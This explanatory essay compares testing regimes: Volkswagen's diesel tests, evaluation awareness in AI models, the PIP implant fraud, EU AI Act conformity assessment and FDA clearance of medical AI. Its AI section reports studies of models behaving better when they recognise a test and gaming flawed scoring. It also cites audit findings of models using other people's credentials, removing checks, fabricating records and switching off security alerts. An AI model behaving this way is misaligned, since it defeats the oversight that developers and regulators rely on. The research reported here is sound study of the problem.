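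A European Commission group was drafting road tests before Volkswagen confessed, and its members supplied most of the ICCT's European data. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a drive on public roads with portable equipment, as well as a revised laboratory test. The driver follows general rules about route and driving style, but no fixed sequence of speeds. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the EU later cut this to 1.43 times. The average car in the ICCT's sample would have far exceeded either limit.

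Roadside sensors have since recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the new rule than from those approved shortly before it. The reform worked mainly by changing what manufacturers built, because a car that must be clean on an unpredictable drive needs emission controls that work most of the time. But the rules exclude extreme temperatures, high altitudes and very aggressive driving, and a car may still emit far more in those conditions.

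### How often AI models notice

AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, even if nobody programs them to. This is called evaluation awareness. Models learn from text that includes material about AI testing, and test tasks often look artificial. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) lists some of the signs OpenAI has described, such as made-up data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. Newer models may recognise tests that looked realistic to earlier ones.

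Volkswagen's staff wrote software to deceive regulators, whereas a model may learn in training to behave differently when it recognises a test, without its developer wanting it to, and AI companies have published much of the evidence themselves. This difference matters to a court deciding whom to punish, but it matters less to someone relying on the test, because either kind of system can pass a test it should fail.

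Researchers can measure how well models recognise tests by asking them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions about whether the record came from a test. Its score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI beat its predecessors.

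Some of that skill may come from irrelevant clues. All the models rated conversations written by one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, as more like real use than those written by others, and differences of this kind accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores for real-use records. The real-use records also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question on its own. This reasoning assumes that models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

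Other researchers read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in an experimental model. But Li and colleagues cite an earlier Apollo study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed being tested in up to a third of runs, so such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which test produced them. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

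A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the freely downloadable models it examined almost never mentioned testing, and warned that monitoring only a model's output will miss awareness the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic says evaluation awareness in its Claude Mythos 5 is significant and "not always verbalized".

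For a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore also looked at the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed records of the company's automated safety audit, and an AI judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

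### What models do once they notice

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. The most direct way to check whether recognition affects behaviour is to change only what the model believes about its situation. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that contained a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

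peralice calls the work "very tentative", and these figures come from one task. A second finding from the same post is closer to the diesel case. Across a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, which looks like a real gain in safety. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, however, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. peralice's tentative conclusion was that it games weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the clear improvement was limited to certain recognisable kinds of exploit.

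Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae, the test measured whether the models heeded warnings they came across while working, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57–84% of test runs and 5–23% of real ones.

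The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. When models correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, they heeded them 61% of the time. The rate was only 23% when they mistook it for a test of whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because a model that suspects a planted instruction will ignore a genuine warning. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model that it was being evaluated, its results did not change significantly, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its results strongly in opposite directions.

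OpenAI published this study about its own models, and it benefits from a finding that they behave better with customers than in tests. The tests also matched real cases only approximately. But there is independent evidence that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought a test was measuring its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the test was probing its limits.

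Apollo's results run in the opposite direction to OpenAI's. Hobbhahn reports that researchers saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and less when they strengthened it. The evidence shows that a test result can be wrong in either direction, and that an examiner needs to know which before correcting for it. It doesn't support a general rule that models behave well when they notice a test.

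In the worst case, a model behaves safely in every test it recognises. If it recognises a share r of the tests, only the remaining (1 − r)n provide evidence about its conduct elsewhere, so the first section's upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − r)n). For a model that recognises 90% of tests, 1,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as 100, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. At 99% recognition the bound is about 30%, and at 100% the tests provide no such evidence. Tests can still expose a model that recognises most of them. For example, a model that misbehaves in half of all real tasks and recognises 90% of tests would fail about 50 of 1,000 tests.

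### Why questions alone can't settle it

Better disguised tests lower r, but no disguise lets an auditor who can only send questions and read the answers distinguish some dangerous systems from safe ones. Suppose one AI system answers everybody safely, while another gives the same safe answers to the auditor's questions but dangerous answers to some questions the auditor never asks. The auditor receives identical answers from both systems and so cannot tell them apart.

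A few tests can be enough to predict how a simple device will behave. If an engineer knows that a gauge's readings follow a straight line, two measurements determine the whole line. A large AI model has billions of adjustable numbers, and many settings of those numbers would produce the same answers to any list of questions but different answers to other questions. Asking more questions helps little, because there are too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber the questions any audit could ask.

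This argument shows that an auditor can't rule out the second system, but it doesn't show how likely that system is. If the auditor's questions are a fair sample of what users ask, and the system can't distinguish them from users' questions, the usual bound on its overall failure rate holds. Even then, no set of questions can establish that the company gave the auditor the same version it sells.

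Auditors can do better than a fixed list by following up on suspicious answers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial audits as one of the company's methods, and Infobae reports that these use AI agents with a lot of computing power to look for failures. The audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in their way, and fabricated records without telling the user. These discoveries prove that faults exist, but an audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that there are none, particularly if the model can recognise the audit and hide its conduct. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that in that case nobody should expect alignment assessments to catch even a model that consistently pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

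### Real conversations, model internals and monitoring

The nearest equivalent to Europe's road test is to test a new model on real conversations. A developer takes users' anonymised exchanges with an existing model and has the new model continue them. OpenAI has warned that a model may still recognise the test if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the earlier messages may be another clue. It still affected whether a conversation looked real after they had replaced up to nine of the latest messages. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked, and only the developer has the records unless it shares them.

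An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express, or suppress that awareness and repeat the test. Volkswagen's regulators could have learned a great deal by reading the engine software line by line, but nobody can yet read a large AI model that way. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* argues that testers wrongly treat awareness as a single quantity, when different beliefs about a test push behaviour in different directions. An auditor who suppresses only some of those beliefs may therefore create a model that behaves like neither the tested version nor the released one.

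Outside assessors also need the company's permission to examine its systems. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four of them access to material such as model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code and training data. One of the four, Transluce, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The terms for Apollo, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions, so readers could know that evidence was missing but be unable to judge it.

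Monitoring a model after release avoids the need to stage a convincing test, because the developer watches it do real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring inside the company caught the model trying to get around restrictions, or to use a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The risk in any single response is therefore low, but at that rate a model giving a million responses a day could still make up to 100 such attempts daily. The figure also excludes any misconduct the monitors missed.

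A monitor usually finds a harmful act during or after the event, which is too late if the first one is catastrophic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company monitors its frontier models in most but not all settings, and that effective monitoring depends on how clearly a model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. Developers can't monitor models that people download and run on their own computers. A model may also be able to interfere with the monitoring system. Infobae recounts a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

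## Breast implants and the European AI Act: private bodies acting for the state

For most of a decade, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, filled the majority of its implants with industrial silicone that nobody had approved for medical use. Throughout that time TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced every visit, so PIP knew when it would be inspected, whereas Volkswagen needed software to detect when its cars were being tested.

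TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, the outside examiner that European law required. The EU's AI Act relies on the same kind of body to assess some high-risk AI systems and lets the makers of many others do the assessment themselves.

### What the CE mark means

European product laws set broad safety requirements and leave most of the technical detail to standards. Once a manufacturer has shown that its product meets the requirements, it signs a declaration of conformity. The manufacturer, rather than a government, then puts the letters CE on the product and can sell it anywhere in the EU. If the product was risky enough to need a notified body, that body's four-digit number usually appears beside the letters.

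Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, warn that a completed assessment often doesn't justify concluding that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement. Depending on the procedure, the notified body examines a specimen of the product, every unit, or mainly the manufacturer's quality system.

A national authority designates each notified body after checking its competence and independence. The manufacturer can choose any body designated for its type of product, in any EU country, and pays that body itself. Because a certificate from any of these bodies allows sale throughout the European market, the manufacturer has a reason to look for a lenient examiner. If ten bodies each had an independent 10% chance of passing a particular dangerous product, a manufacturer that could try them all would have a 65% chance of finding one that passed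 it.

Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's medical-device centre, told the US Congress in 2012 that the European system encouraged this kind of shopping around. He was defending a rival system, but that same year reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* made up a hip implant with dangers like those of a model already withdrawn from sale, and found a notified body willing to approve it. The reporters were looking for a lenient body, as a dishonest manufacturer would, so their success doesn't show how often notified bodies pass dangerous devices.

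### Eight announced visits

Breast implants have been in Europe's highest-risk class of medical devices since 2003. PIP used a procedure called full quality assurance, which required the notified body to examine a file describing the implant's design, audit the company's quality system, inspect its premises, and return periodically to check that the company was following that system. The law also said the body "may" visit without notice and test products.

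TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff hid the unapproved silicone before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland said its job was to check the production process, not the contents of the silicone.

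This fault was in most of the products, unlike the aviation failures that are too rare for testing to find. If two-thirds of the implants contained industrial silicone and a laboratory could recognise it, a random sample of five would have missed it only about once in 240 times. The auditor would have had to take the sample without warning, from the shelves or from hospitals, because PIP could otherwise have supplied five genuine implants. An auditor could also have compared the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

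Surgeons were the first to notice that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. After they reported it, inspectors from the French medical-products agency went to the factory in March 2010 and uncovered the fraud. The inspectors had an advantage over TÜV Rheinland, because the surgeons' reports had given them a reason to be suspicious. By most estimates, 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received the implants by then. A British government review in 2012 found that the implants ruptured about twice as often as other makes, but found no evidence of a long-term risk from the silicone itself. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013.

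### What the courts required of the inspectors

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that regular announced visits were enough when nothing suggested wrongdoing, and that a notified body's work was not meant to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what European law required.

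The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed with the appeal court and held that a notified body's role is to protect the people who will use the device. But it found no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. A notified body must be alert, and once it has evidence that a device may not meet the rules, it must take all the steps needed to decide whether the certificate can stand.

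This rule is a problem because evidence of fraud often comes from the checks that the law left optional. Surgeons' complaints can also provide evidence, but only after patients have been hurt. The court was interpreting a law that used the word "may", and it reasoned that bodies chosen for their expertise and independence need some discretion. The ruling still unsettled the industry, because the European Commission had been recommending unannounced visits since 2013. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that nobody was sure whether notified bodies still had to make these visits.

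The Court of Justice left it to national law to decide when patients can claim compensation from a notified body. The German courts finally dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had already held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, and patients had to return their interim compensation. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in 2021, eleven years after the fraud was discovered, the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Because penalties are so slow and uncertain, they give an examiner only a weak reason to check more carefully.

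### The 2017 reform and the queue it created

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021, turned several of the options in the Schmitt case into duties. For most devices above the lowest risk class, notified bodies must visit the factory without notice at least once every five years and test a sample of products or of the manufacturing process. PIP's fraud lasted long enough that this rule would have required at least one surprise visit. Manufacturers need stronger clinical evidence and must disclose earlier refusals by other notified bodies, which makes it harder to shop around for approval. Experts from the Commission and other countries now help assess a notified body before its own country can designate it.

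By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. Many certificates issued under the old rules were about to expire, and hospitals feared shortages. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, to obtain new certificates.

There is much less evidence that patients are safer. A rise in reported incidents could mean more failures or better reporting, and the European database that should make such reports easier to compare was still incomplete years after the regulation took effect. The extensions also make it harder to compare the old and new systems, because many devices on sale still rely on old certificates. The surprise visits and product tests address the weakness that PIP exploited, so they probably make a similar fraud harder. But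 nobody can yet quantify that benefit and weigh it against the delays.

### Which AI systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems, and has separate rules for frontier models. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to, such as a medical device or a lift, if the law already requires an outside assessment of that product. It can also be high-risk because of its use, and the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

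| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as one that identifies faces in a crowd | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| System for another listed use, such as hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a product that already needs outside assessment | Usually the product's notified body, although some product laws let a maker that follows harmonised standards assess itself | 2 August 2028 |

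The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A harmonised standard is a technical standard European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This gives the standards a lot of influence. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and engineers on standards committees have to work out what that means in practice.

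A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would assess itself under Annex VI of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The company checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets them too. It also checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the software after release match that documentation.

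The provider then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. No outsider tests whether the software treats women and men alike. National authorities can inspect it later, demand documents and impose fines, but the Act doesn't require them to examine every product.

The company must reassess the software after a substantial modification, but not when a system that learns in use changes in ways the company planned and documented at the outset. Jacobs and colleagues see a gap, because Annex VI requires only a one-time check of the quality system. A hiring tool could become more biased as employers' decisions feed back into its training, even if its original assessment was sound. The company's own monitoring might catch this, but no outsider has to verify that the monitoring works.

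A face-recognition system that picks out banned fans at a stadium would be assessed differently, if other laws allowed its use. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, its provider must use a notified body if no harmonised standards exist or the provider has not applied them in full. Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the quality system and examines the technical documentation, including the training and testing data. The body must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It later carries out periodic audits and may test the system again.

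This is considerably more than TÜV Rheinland did at PIP, but the general design is similar. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VII largely follows the EU's standard procedure for full quality assurance with a design examination. The annex requires periodic audits but no unannounced ones. A provider that knew when an audit was due could prepare for it, as PIP did, and a software company could swap one version for another far more easily than a factory could hide drums of silicone.

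If the police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system, a public authority takes the place of the notified body. A system for other buyers would need an outside assessor partly because harmonised standards are missing. If they existed, a provider that applied them in full could choose Annex VI and assess itself instead.

AI built into a product is assessed under the procedure for that product. This can miss risks specific to AI, because lawmakers designed most of those procedures without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues found that some procedures examine the product without auditing the organisation behind it. They also criticised a Commission proposal that, in some cases, would have required an audit of the organisation but not an examination of the AI system. The final law requires both, along with continuing surveillance of the quality system.

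Another gap is that most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even when a wrong diagnosis from one could kill a patient, so the high-risk rules do not cover AI systems in these devices.

### Duties postponed until the examiners are ready

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months and the rules for AI in products by a year. The stated reasons were that standards, which the Commission had originally asked for by April 2025, were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

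*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before their August 2025 deadline for naming the responsible authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would designate notified bodies for medical AI. A notified body for AI also needs a defined scope, such as emotion recognition or systems that process images. The codes for describing that scope became law only on 27 July 2026, so by late 2026 bodies had had only a few months to apply under them.

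To avoid another queue, the European Union lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if the bodies have passed certain checks of their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This arrangement makes more examiners available, but some will have little experience of AI.

The effects of the postponement could last longer than 16 months. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules don't apply to it until its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling copies of the same model without a new assessment. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Software companies update their products often, so many tools will eventually lose the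 exemption, but providers have a reason to describe their changes as minor.

### The argument over self-assessment

The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 125* page, defends self-assessment on the practical grounds that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, whereas systems used in hiring or education pose different kinds of risk. EU lawmakers therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The concern is reasonable, because a body that knows how to test a pacemaker may know little about discrimination, and employers could feel reassured by its certificate without learning anything about the software.

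Critics of self-assessment point to the conflict of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for organisations that assess AI, argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries justifies scepticism. They write about frontier developers, but a maker of hiring software has the same conflict. The argument that certifiers lack experience also tends to perpetuate itself, since they won't learn to assess hiring tools if no law requires outside assessment.

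Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-time inspection can't settle whether a system is safe if it changes or if nobody can follow its workings. They say an outsider must keep examining both the system and the organisation. They work for Germany's accreditation body, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment, though they write in their own names. The PIP case supports their view that the product must be examined as well as the organisation. It also shows that hiring an outsider achieves little if the outsider relies on what the company chooses to show.

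The Omnibus makes one small departure from the auditee-pays model. It covers some systems that need outside assessment and that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. In practice, these are mainly biometric systems. The Commission entrusts their assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the work if it performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly but no longer hires it. Most other providers that need a notified body will still choose their own.

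The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses. It must first consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. Providers don't have to complete these self-assessments until December 2027, and no outsider will routinely check them after that, so the Commission will have to rely for evidence on complaints, incident reports and whatever inspections national authorities choose to make.

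## Medical AI cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA has a long record of reviewing AI systems, unlike the authorities that will enforce Europe's AI Act. It authorised its first two AI-enabled medical devices, both for cervical cancer screening, in 1995, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) reports that the agency's public list of such devices had 1,614 entries by 5 September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA compiles the list by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms.

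### How a device gets clearance

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines what its maker must prove before selling it. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, used the submission numbers on the FDA's list to work out which review route each AI device had taken.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices similar to one already on sale | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one | 1,553 (96.2%) |
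| De Novo classification | Low- or moderate-risk devices with no similar predecessor | Regulatory controls can make the device reasonably safe and effective | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) |

A peer-reviewed count through the end of 2025 also found that 96% of FDA-authorized AI devices went through the 510(k) route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

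To get the first section's X-ray program cleared through the 510(k) route, named after a section of American device law, its maker would first choose a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and show that the program has the same intended use. The maker would then compare the technology of the two devices. If they work differently, it must show that the differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness, and that its program is as safe and effective as the predicate. It can often do this by running the program on stored X-rays that radiologists have labelled and counting the misses and false alarms.

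If the FDA agrees, the company may sell the program without first trying it on new patients, and other companies may use it as a predicate for their own. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, points out that clearance doesn't establish that a program has a clinical benefit or that two cleared programs would give comparable results.

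### Where a chain of comparisons can lead

Each device has to match only its predicate, so small losses can add up. Suppose a trial showed that the first X-ray program finds 95% of collapsed lungs. Suppose also that each successor finds two percentage points fewer than its predicate, and that the FDA considers the two equivalent despite that gap. The tenth successor would find only 75%, although it passed the same comparison as the others.

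A chain of clearances can also continue after the first device in it is recalled. In 1998 the FDA cleared a mesh for treating incontinence partly because it resembled an earlier product called ProteGen. ProteGen's maker recalled it the following year, but the newer mesh stayed on sale and became a predicate for others.

The FDA often clears AI devices by comparing them with earlier products, called predicates, that worked quite differently. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* traced the predicates of the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024, and found that 50 of the 141 different main predicates did not use AI. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found that intensive care devices typically differed little from their predicates, for example by using a new algorithm or excluding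 children. However, three products, including one that helps to check the position of breathing tubes, had predicates intended for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

These studies don't show that accuracy has declined along any chain. Newer algorithms are often better than older ones, and FDA reviewers look at performance tests for each new device. But a buyer who learns only that a program is equivalent to its predicate doesn't know how good either one is.

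### The evidence in the files

Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Roughly half reported no clinical performance study, according to IntuitionLabs. For almost a quarter of the devices, the maker stated that it had done no such study, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA may have seen more evidence than the summaries contain, since they leave out much of what makers submit. Some software, such as a program that only sharpens images, may not need a study in patients.

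A later study in *PLOS Digital Health* looked for trials of 1,357 cleared devices. It found registered prospective trials, which collect new data according to a plan fixed in advance, for only 34 of them. Industry led 32 of those trials. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that researchers had assessed three devices for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

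A program that is accurate on stored images may not help the doctors who use it. In 1998 the FDA approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, through its strictest review process for devices, and such software became standard in American clinics. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared hundreds of thousands of mammograms that radiologists had read either with or without such software. The radiologists found 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it. The study was not a randomised trial, but it found no evidence that the software helped.

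### What recalls show

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and when the FDA cleared the device.

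The study also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Reuters described this as about twice the recall rate of all devices authorised under similar rules, but the comparison is about when recalls happen, not how many devices they affect. Early recalls are bound to make up a large share in a young field, because many of the devices haven't been on sale long enough to have late ones. Lee and colleagues allowed for this and estimated that about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year and a further 3.1% in the next two years combined, so the risk does seem to be highest at the start.

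The link between missing validation and recalls is less certain. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43 by August 2024. At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with anything from a slightly lower risk to one more than three times as high. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they are not independent tests of the link. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the earlier study.

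Something other than validation may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and suggested that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Publicly traded companies may also sell more units, giving more hospitals the chance to notice a fault.

A recall means that a faulty device got through clearance, but also that somebody found the fault and acted on it. If 10% of devices have a serious fault and surveillance finds half of those devices, the recall rate is 5%, the same as if only 5% were faulty and surveillance found them all. A field with no recalls could be very safe, or it could have no surveillance.

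There is some evidence that surveillance of AI devices works. Ren and colleagues found that devices flagged by a tool that gathers reports of harm were about four times as likely to be recalled, although the interval was very wide (1.01 to 13.10). Correcting the fault can then take years. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

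There is also no good count of the dangerous devices the FDA has kept off the market. The agency discloses which devices it clears but generally not which ones it turns away, so its successes are harder to see than its failures.

### Injuries after an AI upgrade

Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The system was sold without AI for about three years, during which there were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In 2021, its maker announced the addition of AI. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people had been injured by November 2025. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

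These reports are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show whether the AI made the operations more dangerous. Nobody has confirmed them, and the FDA doesn't intend them to establish causes. They also don't include the number of operations. If surgeons used the system more than ten times as often after the upgrade, the rate of reported problems would have fallen. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury.

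### A sepsis model that nobody had to clear

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a model that uses those records to warn of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it without FDA clearance.

Epic reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, and guessing would give 0.5. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on their own hospital's patients that found a figure of 0.63. In that test, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according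 to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. At those rates, in a hospital where 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the model would produce about 190 alerts, 23 of them correct, and miss the other 47 patients with sepsis.

The model also performed poorly at hospitals other than Michigan. The meta-analysis of three outside studies found a combined score of 0.65, but results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic had claimed (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help much.

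Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same hospitals. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct, roughly twice the old version's share. The study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, mostly because Epic advises against using scores from before a patient's first blood count.

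Outside researchers found the fault and Epic improved the product without a regulator's involvement. But nobody could make hospitals stop using the old version. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the replacement, more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

FDA clearance might not have prevented this. Reviewers might have questioned the use of antibiotic orders, but they would also have seen Epic's own favourable results. In draft guidance issued in 2025, the agency suggested at least three geographically diverse American sites as a possible benchmark for validating an AI device, and Epic's results came from three sites. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. Their results support this, because the score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

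### Approving software before it changes

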